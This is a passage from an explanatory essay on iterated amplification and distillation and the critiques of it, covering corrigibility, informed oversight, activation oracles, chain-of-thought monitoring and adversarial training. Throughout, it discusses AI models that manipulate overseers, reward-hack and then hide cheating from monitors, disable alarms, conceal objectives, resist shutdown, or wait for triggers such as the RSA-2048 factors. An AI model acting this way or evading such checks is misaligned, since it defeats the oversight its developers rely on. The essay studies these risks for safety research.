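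This answers the counterexample as stated, but it leaves smaller gaps. The critic pointed out that a tree could be right at 99 of 100 training steps and miss a malign model at the remaining one. Christiano suggested freezing a model once it seems acceptable and then checking it for much longer. That works well when the tree misses a problem by chance. If each check independently has a 90% chance of finding an existing problem, all three of three checks will miss it only once in a thousand times. But if the tree misses the problem because none of its workers knows what to look for, repeating the check won't help.

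Splitting up the check creates a similar difficulty. If it consists of 10,000 subquestions and the workers answer 99.99% of them correctly, one answer is still wrong, and it may be the one that would have exposed the model. So the induction needs checks whose errors are independent of the flaws they are meant to detect, not just checks that are accurate on average. This is hard to arrange when each new model learns from a tree made of its predecessors.

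Christiano did not claim to know that the task is feasible. He said that the literal request to find a bad input won't work, and that finding a version that does was an important research goal. He thought "we are just screwed anyway" if no tree can certify a model as benign.

### Good behavior that depends on weakness

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had no real objection to distillation itself, and regarded its success as more of an empirical question. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he doubted that there was a stable property for repeated amplification and distillation to preserve. For example, a spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't affect which messages people send. If an agent A[n] behaves well on its tasks with the options it has, one might show that the next agent, A[n+1], behaves well on the same tasks with the same options. But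 another round is meant to give A[n+1] harder tasks and more options, and A[n]'s good behavior is weak evidence that A[n+1] will behave well under those conditions.

Armstrong also described how the loop could produce manipulative models without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, accepts the first plan that looks good and stops the other copies. Distilling this procedure favors models that quickly produce plans H will accept. After a few more rounds, the models may be experts at manipulating H, who by then depends on them to detect manipulation. Looking for corrupted models may not help, since it also selects for corrupted models that look innocent. Wei Dai raised the same problem about training, but here the selection pressure comes from H's own choices.

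By September 2018 Armstrong had a clearer statement of Christiano's position, in which the property that has to survive includes the ability to judge the next model in a way that preserves the whole property, including that ability. Armstrong agreed that such a property would carry over from round to round, but he found it much less intuitive than "a nice agent will make sure its successor is nice." H would have to be confident that the first assistant is safe and also that its judgment, and the judgment of everything it approves, will remain good at any level of power. Armstrong expected that a property simple enough to check would either fail to carry over or be too narrow to make an AI friendly. He expected that a rich enough property would already contain all of human values, which would make the induction unnecessary.

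One reader calculated that if the property has a 99.9% chance of surviving each round, it has a 90% chance of surviving a hundred rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. Smaller steps make each new model easier to check but require more rounds. The calculation assumes that later rounds never repair earlier failures. Christiano would deny this for small errors, since a corrigible model helps to correct them, but the assumption seems right for a model that has turned against its overseers.

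### Corrigible to whom

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong asked what corrigibility demands in practice. In his example, an aging billionaire is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The valet could put flattering pictures of one nephew on top, which is plainly manipulation. He could do better by asking what the billionaire cares about and choosing a fair sample. But if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery, it is unclear whether the valet should coax him into admitting it. If the billionaire is becoming senile, it is also unclear whether the valet should serve him as he is now or as he used to be.

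Armstrong concluded that a list of forbidden methods can't define corrigibility, because an AI that can persuade anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation doesn't need those methods. We would have to judge the AI by what it persuades people of, which requires knowing what they truly value. An AI that knew those values could act on them directly, so corrigibility would add little.

Christiano replied that we can judge an AI by what it is trying to do. The user can ask what the AI wants to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe X, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it lies, further questions will tend to expose inconsistencies, unless it tells an elaborate set of consistent lies. There is therefore little middle ground between an AI that cooperates and one that is working hard to deceive. Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined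 corrigibility precisely.

Armstrong thought this was better than the other versions he had seen, but noted that an AI could steer the billionaire while truthfully answering that it was helping him write his will. Wei Dai's objection applies even if the AI isn't manipulative. He imagined one that honestly believes the user ought to value X and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. Its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, and in making the arguments easy to follow, it also makes them very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, get honest answers and still end up with a mistaken view.

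Wei Dai then asked whether the AI is supposed to be corrigible to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. If it is the original user, nothing pulls the AI back once it has changed the user's mind, so there is no basin of attraction. If it is the current user, the basin exists but the AI can move it. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they want, and pointed out that people who think without an AI also get moral questions wrong. He considered protecting against this kind of drift a separate, less urgent problem. Wei Dai worried that small misunderstandings about how users want their values to change could grow into large ones.

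In the earlier equation, the error can stay close to zero while the AI and its user drift together. The induction would have worked, even though the result might horrify the person who started it.

Wei Dai also doubted that restricted workers could teach corrigibility. He said that when he tries to be corrigible, he builds a model of the user from all the available information, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for an action that keeps the user in control. Someone who sees two words at a time can do very little of this. According to *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, learning from people in large chunks risks corrupting them and then learning the corrupted version, while small chunks leave out necessary information.

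Christiano had argued a year earlier, in *Corrigibility*, that an agent needs to know very little to be corrigible, because even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that they want the off switch to work and don't want the robot to lie to them. This is plausible for obvious cases like these, but less reassuring about the valet, who needs to know the billionaire well to tell help from manipulation.

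### The debate with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's objections began with amplification. He argued that the good intentions of small workers apply only to what they understand, so if the group designs something that none of them understands, their intentions have no influence on it. He compared this to a person who follows rules for processing Chinese text without understanding Chinese, whose own taste in food can't affect what the system orders in a restaurant. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but argued that misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with agents that don't do these kinds of optimization, combine them without adding any, and repeat.

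Yudkowsky's central objection about distillation was what he called the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily test whether it does, but it is much harder to test that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out cell phone signals. Training rewards what developers can test, so it may produce a system that does the job but also does something else.

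Exact imitation of a decent person would avoid this problem, and Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in the scheme. But he wanted to know how quickly the safety disappears as the copy gets less exact. A copy of Christiano that is five IQ points duller but otherwise identical should be nearly as safe as the original. But if we know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, the copy could have any dangerous trait that people can't detect. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI capable of imitating people well enough would already be very powerful, so developers would need to make it safe before using it to make anything else safe.

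Christiano replied that he had never relied on exact imitation. He expected the models to make mistakes "all over the place," and he aimed to ensure that being less capable didn't make them malign. To deal with unwanted side effects, he relied on a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's thinking and on methods for finding situations where the model would fail. He had earlier suggested training very many models and looking for disagreements among them, but had become pessimistic about that approach. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be too much.

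They also disagreed about whether a model can learn corrigibility at all. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility probably had a core simpler than the whole of human values, but that training on labeled examples was very unlikely to find that core. In his view, almost any effective way of thinking leads away from deference. He compared training a model to defer with training it to say that 51 is prime. A model that is good at arithmetic will keep discovering that 51 is 3 times 17, despite the training.

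Christiano thought Yudkowsky was asking whether a model that learns to be corrigible in one situation will remain so in a new one. His own plan didn't depend on this, since he intended to keep training on new situations as they arose. He cared about how much larger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. He guessed that about half of their disagreement was over amplification and the other half over whether anything like current training methods can provide a worst-case guarantee. His reply doesn't remove Yudkowsky's difficulty, because a model that keeps rediscovering reasons to resist correction would violate the control guarantee, and further training may come too late.

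Yudkowsky's side still argues that an AI with almost any goal will try to avoid shutdown, because shutdown makes the goal less likely to succeed. The argument appears in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Corrigibility Transformation* is more hopeful and offers a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance. The method uses the AI's prediction of how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. An AI that receives that amount even when it accepts an update gains nothing by resisting.

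Such a method would show that a goal can be corrigible and still competitive, which is part of what Yudkowsky doubts. Developers would still have to ensure that training gives the fast model this goal rather than another that produces the same answers until training ends. Christiano intended to do this with informed oversight and reliability on the worst inputs, and he told Yudkowsky that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible.

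## Informed oversight: whether the tree can know what the fast model knows

To train or check the fast model, the tree must recognize when the model is doing something wrong. The tree is more capable than the model, but it can still miss a decisive fact. Christiano described this as the informed oversight problem in 2016 and restated it in 2019. An agent A takes an action, an overseer B scores it, and training pushes A toward actions with higher scores. A solution would ensure that B knows everything A knows that bears on whether the action is good. In iterated amplification, A is the fast model and B is the tree.

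### Copied essays and broken alarms

Suppose B asks A for an original essay and gives A a large library to draw on. A could instead copy an essay from an obscure book. Even if B is a better critic than A on every subject, B has no time to read the whole library, so a well-chosen copy gets a high score. B would notice the copying within minutes if told which book to open. A knows which book it is, but telling B would lower A's score.

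Christiano's later example is an agent that defends a computer network. B can see every bit the agent sees and still miss an intrusion, because it may look like ordinary traffic. If B gives a high score whenever no attack seems to have happened, the agent can earn that score by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms that would have revealed them.

The model could know more than B, despite being less capable, because training adjusts its parameters over a huge number of examples and keeps whatever helps, including ways of reasoning that nobody designed. B can study the same examples, but its explicit methods may not recover everything the model learned. Wei Dai suggested that the difference might be memory, since the model retains something from every example while B starts each evaluation from the same fixed knowledge. Christiano thought the problem was not obviously hopeless, because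 B has access to the training data, but he saw no guarantee that B could use the data as well as the model does.

### Why distillation needs a solution

Imitation keeps the fast model from learning to exploit whatever the tree's ratings miss. But Christiano held that imitation also needs informed oversight, because the tree must still check whether training has produced an inner optimizer. That check is useless if the tree can inspect a harmful output without recognizing the harm.

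Christiano also didn't see how a scheme limited to imitation could compete, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Wei Dai wondered what it would add, given that the tree can already demonstrate answers at the level the model is supposed to reach. Rating answers also takes a lot of compute. If the overseer uses ten times as much compute per answer as the model, it has to rate fewer than one in ten answers, or rating will use more compute than running the model.

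Wei Dai asked why B couldn't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. The model would be weaker for a while, but later rounds of amplification could make up the loss. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that using such actions may be an important part of acting intelligently. An agent that can't use action X until the tree understands it may wait many rounds, and by then a competitor's model will be using some action Y that takes an even more capable tree to understand.

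A rule that lets B accept X because it has worked before would also let B accept breaking the alarms, because B can only confirm that an action has looked good before, and breaking the alarms consistently has. The rule is also hard to state precisely, because every action has some consequences that B understands and others that it doesn't.

Wei Dai pointed out that people run the same risk without any AI. Someone with an unreliable intrusion detector might try many changes to a network, find one that happens to silence the detector, and then make more changes like it. Christiano agreed that the risk arises whenever an overseer reasons that similar actions have worked before. But an overseer that never reasons this way gives up a lot of performance, so he wanted B to learn what A knows.

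### Knowledge that needs the whole sentence

Bounded context makes this much harder. The tree has to be at least as well informed as a model that reads everything, even though each worker sees only about two words.

Translation is a good test. The fast model can have learned a feel for whole sentences from its earlier training on human text, and reinforcement learning lets it try translations that the tree would never have written. It may choose a phrase because it suits the tone of the whole sentence, or because it slants the meaning in a way that happens to score well. To tell which, the tree has to work out the effect of a sentence that no worker has read in full.

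Christiano sketched how it might do this. For every way of cutting the sentence in two, some workers list the plausible meanings of each half, and others judge which combinations make sense. The workers pass along most of the content as pointers, without reading it. Wei Dai proposed a 20-word test sentence about "some of the undisciplined children" in a class who couldn't sit still. It could mean that only certain undisciplined children were restless, or that undisciplined children in general tended to be. Christiano's quick version of the procedure found only one of these readings. He said the tree would have to go much deeper to find the other, perhaps by searching a large database of how people use such phrases.

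The sentence has only 19 places for the first cut, but there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting until single words remain. Workers can share results, so the tree needn't try each one separately. It still has to do a lot of explicit work to recover an ambiguity that a fluent reader may notice at once.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that a fluent reader relies on implicit knowledge, which low-bandwidth oversight rules out. The tree can use only knowledge that someone has made explicit, but training doesn't limit the fast model in this way.

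Feedback may widen the gap. If a customer returns a batch of bad translations, ordinary training adjusts every parameter according to how much it contributed to the errors, while the human H in the tree stays fixed. One participant in the discussion suggested that the tree could start from the corrected translation, trace back which of its earlier answers should have been different, and store the lesson in notes for future tasks. Wei Dai doubted this would work. A programmer debugging translation software can sense that an intermediate result is wrong, but a worker that sees only two words can't.

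Hubinger's doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could compete is therefore a serious problem for informed oversight. In his own version, people do much of the early checking, with tools good enough to let them understand simple models without help. Wei Dai noted that this seems to assume an overseer who reads freely. As far as Wei Dai knew, Christiano was still evenly split between the two kinds of overseer. If Hubinger is right, developers may have to choose between an overseer that is hard to attack and one that can keep up with the model.

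Some checks suit small workers, such as detecting plagiarism. One worker can compare a few words of the essay with a few words of a book, and others can count the matches. The tree's only difficulty is finding the right book. Bounded context matters most when the model's advantage comes from how it reads rather than from which texts it has seen.

### Explanations that come with the action

One possible remedy is to have A explain each action and to reward it for informative explanations. A's reward is then

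V(y, e) + I(e, y),

where V is B's evaluation of action y after reading explanation e, and I measures how much the explanation tells B.

The two terms can conflict. Suppose B gives a copied essay 10 points if it doesn't know the essay was copied, and 0 if it does. An original essay is worth 6, and a good explanation adds 3. A then gets 9 points for an original essay with an explanation, 3 for a copied essay with an explanation that admits the copying, and 10 for a copied essay with no explanation, so A scores highest by copying and not disclosing it.

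*Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (Saunders) proposes removing the conflict. B evaluates each action before reading its explanation, but can use everything it has learned from earlier explanations. It then rewards the explanation only for new information. Admitting to a copy now earns 10 + 3 = 13 points the first time. After that, B can recognize the trick, so the same copy earns nothing. A has no reason to save explanations for later, because each action is a separate episode and A learns to maximize only the current episode's reward.

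This works only if explanations generalize. "I copied page 40 of this book" protects B against one instance of copying, while an account of how A finds obscure books might protect it against thousands. Saunders acknowledged that such explanations would be hard to train, because each kind earns a high reward only once. A may also be able to deceive B long before it can explain how, and B can't detect the deception during that time. Some deceptions may have no explanation that generalizes.

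Explanations help even less against a model that is already pursuing a different goal. One critic imagined an agent that searches all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal and looks good to B when paired with some normal explanation, then outputs the plan and the explanation. Wei Dai replied that training should favor a similar agent that puts more weight on looking good and less on the malicious goal, until the malicious goal disappears. The critic agreed this should happen in theory, but said reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best agent in practice.

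### A large penalty for a small chance of detection

B doesn't have to catch every copied essay if the penalty for being caught is high enough. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* borrows this idea from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is.

Let g be what A gains from a forbidden action, q the chance that B detects it, and P the penalty. The action has a negative expected reward if

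(1 − q)g − qP < 0, or P > g(1 − q)/q.

If B checks 1,000 randomly chosen books from a library of a million, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the one that A copied. To deter copying that gains A 1, the penalty must then exceed 999. B doesn't need to know q exactly, since a penalty computed from a lower bound on q is also large enough.

The argument assumes that A understands the rule. A model that learns only from its own rewards could copy 1,000 essays and still have a 37% chance of never being caught, and each undetected copy would reinforce the habit.

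Saunders identified other problems. A may not know whether its essay resembles a book it has never read. It might then avoid writing about Shakespeare, because so many books discuss him, and write about an obscure blog post instead. If A is unsure whether an action is forbidden, it also has an incentive to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they were forbidden. More fundamentally, B must have some chance of finding the evidence. Checking randomly chosen books works because one of the books contains the copied text. If two-word workers can't recognize a slanted translation whatever they check, then q is 0 and no penalty is large enough.

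### What "everything the model knows" means

Christiano tried to define the goal more precisely with a property he called ascription universality. Informally, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any computation simpler than itself.

The definition first needs a way to determine what a computation believes. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, it is reasonable to say that the program "knows" the number is prime. One could also treat a chess program as trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. Christiano didn't choose a single method, so a universal system has to do at least as well as the computation's beliefs under any reasonable method of attributing them.

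Let E₁ be the tree's expectations, E₂ those attributed to the fast model, and E our own. The tree's beliefs dominate the model's if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, we would still trust the tree's estimate after learning what the model thinks. If the model behaves as if a computer design has a backdoor and the tree reports that it has none, we would expect there to be none. This is a demanding condition, because it requires us to believe that the tree has already taken into account whatever the model knows.

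Christiano thought that models which simply "work" were the hardest case. If a mathematician's intuitions have been right whenever anyone checked them, it is reasonable to trust them on new questions. But the process behind them might be giving true answers only to earn trust that it plans to exploit, and none of its answers so far would reveal this. A universal system would have to know about the plan.

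Wei Dai asked whether the tree would therefore have to reverse-engineer the whole model, which he thought would be far too slow to compete. Christiano replied that the tree only needs the facts the model knows. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though running it is much easier than choosing a good line by hand.

Bounded context also causes a problem for the definition. Christiano pointed out that restricting what people see removes any human know-how that only works on large inputs, so the system isn't universal as judged by someone who has that know-how. It could still be universal as judged by someone who lacks it. He compared this to being told that an AI would seem safe to someone who didn't know much chemistry. He thought one should still be pretty happy to hear that, but he took the problem as a sign that the definition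 needed improvement.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even when the tree can split a question into pieces, a dishonest model may be able to hide an error among them. Suppose it defends a false answer with an argument of 10,000 steps, and finding the bad step would take more work than anyone can do. An honest critic knows the answer is wrong but can't point to the mistake. Researchers who work on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

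*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the step. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. The estimator can do well without knowing which claim is false, as long as the prover can't tell in which direction its probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent needs.

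The method suits bounded workers because the judge only has to settle the small claim at the end. But the proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. It also assumes that the question splits into pieces that somebody can judge, and a feel for whole sentences may not split that way.

### Asking the model

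If the fast model knows something that the tree doesn't, the simplest solution is to ask it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines why this is difficult. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake one.

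To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. Developers could therefore add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the AI believes about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they get the same training score. In the theft with the fake diamond, the human simulator would say that the diamond is safe. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

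If a tree replaces the human, the same problem arises on harder questions. A reporter trained on the tree's answers could learn to predict what the tree would conclude, which is what distillation by imitation already trains the fast model to do. The more closely the model imitates a tree of bounded workers, the less its answers reveal about anything only the model has noticed.

Christiano and his coauthors looked for methods that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they found a single plausible counterexample. A rejected method might still work on the networks that developers actually build.

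### Looking inside

The tree could also inspect the model's internal calculations. *informed oversight*, a 2016 restatement of the problem, considers letting B see A's thought processes, but notes that B would then have to understand how A's mind works. It adds that a solution that assumes less about A would be better.

Christiano argued that inspection might be easier for deliberate harm than for ordinary mistakes. In a malign failure, the model uses its intelligence against its users, so some part of the network must be intelligent. Only training can make a part intelligent, and it can't develop a part that never does anything on the training inputs. So the part behind a malign failure must already be active during training, even though it behaves well there. The tree can then study that part on inputs it already has, instead of searching through 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible ones.

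He illustrated this with aliens who use human evolution to breed mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they receive, and their behavior in tests shows nothing wrong. But if the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, even while the humans were doing mathematics, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

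This argument doesn't cover a trigger phrase like "seven green ladders" that makes the model produce nonsense, because producing nonsense needs no intelligent machinery. It also doesn't guarantee that the tree will understand what it sees. The machinery that would plan an escape may be the same machinery that plans good answers, and the tree has to work out what that machinery would do in other conditions. One of Christiano's critics thought inspection could add safety, but probably couldn't be guaranteed to reveal every possible failure in a form people could understand.

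Christiano also warned against casually training away whatever failures inspection reveals. Repeated training might eliminate the failures the tree can understand and leave the ones it can't. If developers find one potential catastrophe and aren't very confident in their methods, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

A calculation supports this advice, even if developers discard each malign model they catch and start again. Suppose inspection catches 90% of malign models and never raises a false alarm. If 10 of every 100 training runs produce a malign model, 91 models pass inspection and one of them is malign. If 90 of every 100 runs do, 19 models pass and 9 of them are malign, so a model that passes has a 47% chance of being malign. Passing inspection is therefore much less reassuring when many other models have failed it. Training the model directly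 against the inspection could be even worse, because the model may learn to evade it.

Hubinger nonetheless wanted to include the inspection in the training objective, because he expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would have to push strongly toward it. He considered making passing the inspection a requirement rather than a score to maximize, but doubted this would do much to prevent gaming, since many inner optimizers would have a reason to fool the inspection. He hoped instead to train models that would never have such a reason, for example because they are corrigible or care only about their current answer.

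### Audits and activation oracles

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) have since tested whether inspection can reveal a model's hidden objective, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated ratings used to train chatbots, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

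This result is encouraging for an overseer with full access to the model and its history. But Marks and colleagues had planted one objective through training data that the successful teams could search, and the teams knew they were doing an audit. An objective that arose by accident might not be traceable in the data. The auditors were also people who could read without a context limit, so the result doesn't show that a tree of bounded workers could do the same.

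A more direct approach is to train one model to explain another's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations. They found that these models worked in settings unlike their training and matched or exceeded the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

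An oracle is a copy of the model under investigation with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and reserved positions where researchers insert the activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a typical use, on a model built for studying whether models can tell that they are being tested. The researchers take activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network and ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They compare how strongly the oracle favors each answer, and they present the options in both orders because a model may favor the option it read last. A reliable answer would be very useful against a model that behaves well only while it thinks training continues.

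Like other overseers, oracles may miss the most important information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information present in the activations from what the oracle can turn into the right answer, and examines blind spots for particular concepts. The activations might contain a sign of deception that the oracle doesn't report. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that an oracle also answers in plain text without indicating its certainty. It may answer even when its confidence is low. Asking it to state its confidence is not a reliable fix, since a language model's stated confidence can be nearly unrelated to whether its answer is correct.

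Oracles are also hard to reconcile with bounded context. In the setup used in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the oracle receives an activation for every token (a word or part of a word) in the input at once, so it is another fast model that reads everything. Even one activation usually contains thousands of numbers, far more than Christiano was comfortable showing a worker. The tree could pass the activations to the oracle without showing them to any worker, and accept only a yes or no in return. That would protect the workers from persuasive content but not from a wrong answer, and they could not check the oracle themselves.

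### Reasoning text as a partial record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which restores some of what distillation removes. The overseer can check this text for false steps or bad intentions, much as an investigator would read the tree's log.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether a weaker model could detect cheating by a stronger one. The stronger model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The weaker model caught 95% of cases when it could read the stronger model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. So a less capable overseer can sometimes get information that a more capable model has, because that model writes it in its reasoning.

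They also tested Christiano's warning by penalizing the model when the monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, and the monitor lost most of its value. Developers who want to rely on reasoning text therefore have a strong reason not to penalize the model for what it writes there.

The text can be incomplete even without such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a model used the hint to choose its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A tree's log includes every message that influenced the answer, because workers can pass information to one another only through logged messages. But a language model also carries information forward in its activations, so something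 can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

Reading the text may be risky for the overseer too. A long chain of reasoning could contain the kind of persuasive argument that bounded context was supposed to keep away from the workers. The workers could read it a few words at a time, but might then miss a bad intention that only becomes clear over several paragraphs.

Future models may also be harder to monitor than current ones. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can detect misbehavior from what a model writes, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

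## Robust distillation: limiting failure on the worst inputs

Even if the tree recognizes every catastrophic answer it checks, someone has to find the inputs that produce such answers before the fast model receives them in use. In 2018 Christiano described the goal as a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. Robust distillation trains the fast model toward this goal as well as toward the tree's answers.

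Christiano listed the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance among the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with familiar methods might be impossible. His hope depended on an overseer smarter than the model. He thought earlier researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model smarter than its overseer.

### Malign and benign failures

Christiano calls a failure benign if the model meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker, as a computer with a security hole can. In a malign failure, the model stays competent but works toward a goal that nobody intended.

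Christiano wanted to eliminate only the malign failures. These systematically favor whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, and they are dangerous even if no other dangerous technology exists. Benign failures can also be disastrous when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can, but they don't systematically favor any particular outcome. Christiano also thought malign failures were less likely, and that developers might be able to rule them out completely. He didn't think this was possible or necessary for benign failures.

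This leaves out much of the purpose of restricting the workers. If a stranger sends a message that gets the fast model to send them money, the model has served an outside attacker, which can be a benign failure in this sense. The tree kept such messages sealed so that they couldn't work. A fast model that never fails malignly could therefore still be much easier to attack than the tree it learned from.

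The boundary between mistakes and malice is also blurry. A system might predict a person's preferences and then search for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search applies all the system's intelligence to the wrong goal. Christiano hoped that corrigible systems would separate mistakes from malice more clearly, but he called this highly speculative.

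In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger calls behavior that meets Christiano's standard "acceptable" and gives Christiano's two conditions for a good definition of the term. First, developers should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behavior shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting.

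Hubinger added two more conditions in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019): training must be able to find an acceptable model without much trouble, and an amplified overseer must be able to verify that the model is acceptable. He argued that the second condition favors properties of a model's internal mechanism, because an overseer can check a mechanism by inspecting it but can verify a purely behavioral property only by testing every input.

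One candidate is myopia, meaning that the model optimizes only its current answer. Without myopia, a model that learns to predict a person who consults it might give blank answers to make that person easier to predict later. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubted that a short horizon was enough. He wrote that a system optimizing only for the next second would consume all the world's resources in the first half of that second if this helped it in the second half.

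### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training is the most direct way to look for unacceptable behavior. In iterated amplification, it would work as follows:

1. A second model, the adversary, proposes an input x.
2. The fast model answers with p(x).
3. The tree judges whether p(x) is catastrophic.
4. If it is, training penalizes the fast model for that answer and rewards the adversary for finding x.
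5. The adversary searches for failures in the updated model, and the loop continues until it stops finding any.

In a Redwood Research project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial training can make a model reliable enough when a single failure would be catastrophic. They used a harmless task as a stand-in, which the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) describes. A model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes the next one, and it must never introduce an injury that wasn't already in the story. A separate classifier filtered the model's sentences, and contractors looked for injuries that it missed. After adversarial training, the contractors needed about twice as long to find one, but they could still do it in under an hour.

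The basic limit of adversarial search is that finding no failures doesn't prove there are none. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would find 23 failures, and a thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce failures that the adversary never found.

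Christiano suggested several ways to make the search easier. Developers could amplify the adversary so that it is also a tree, or give it tools for reading the fast model's internals. They could also simplify or distort the fast model's inputs so that the adversary can fake realistic ones more easily.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

A model can fail on inputs that no adversary can produce. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring contest. Nobody has published these factors, so an adversary could understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to trigger the bad behavior, because that would require factoring the number. If someone publishes the factors a decade later, the model will see them and act against its users.

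A deceptive model could use any condition that is easy to recognize and hard to fake, such as news from after its training.

Relaxed adversarial training changes the adversary's task. Instead of an actual input, the adversary provides a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048," and the overseer judges how the model would behave on an input that fits it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. If α is a description, he approximates the chance of unacceptable behavior in use as

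P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α).

P(α) is the probability that an input in use fits the description, and the last term is the probability that the model then behaves unacceptably. If one input in ten million contains the factors and the model is certain to misbehave on those inputs, the product is one in ten million. A service with a billion queries a day would then fail about 100 times daily.

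Whether a model can pass the test depends on which descriptions of inputs are allowed. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but not "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone," since no model could pass if that were allowed. Hubinger's formula instead gives little weight to descriptions that real inputs are unlikely to fit. But it may be hard to tell whether any input fits a description. For example, a model could fail only on a text that a standard hash function maps to all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it.

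The overseer then has to predict what the model would do with an input that nobody can write down, which depends on reading the model's internals. Hubinger's conditions are demanding even if the overseer is trustworthy. For any bad model, there must be a description that would convince the overseer the model is bad, and the adversary must be able to find it. The overseer must also be right when it thinks a failure is unlikely.

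One alternative is to let the adversary change part of the model's internal computation. If the model contains something like "if RSA-2048 is factored, do harm," a small edit could remove the condition and leave "do harm." But a deceptive model could hide the condition so thoroughly that no small edit would expose it. The test could also penalize a good model for an ability it needs, such as predicting what a hostile AI would do, because a small edit might turn the prediction into a plan.

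Descriptions are no help against a model that misbehaves at random, because nothing about the input predicts when it will do so. Let m be the number of acceptable steps seen in training and n the number of steps in use. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, and training and use are otherwise identical, the chance of at least one failure in use is

n / (m + n + 1).

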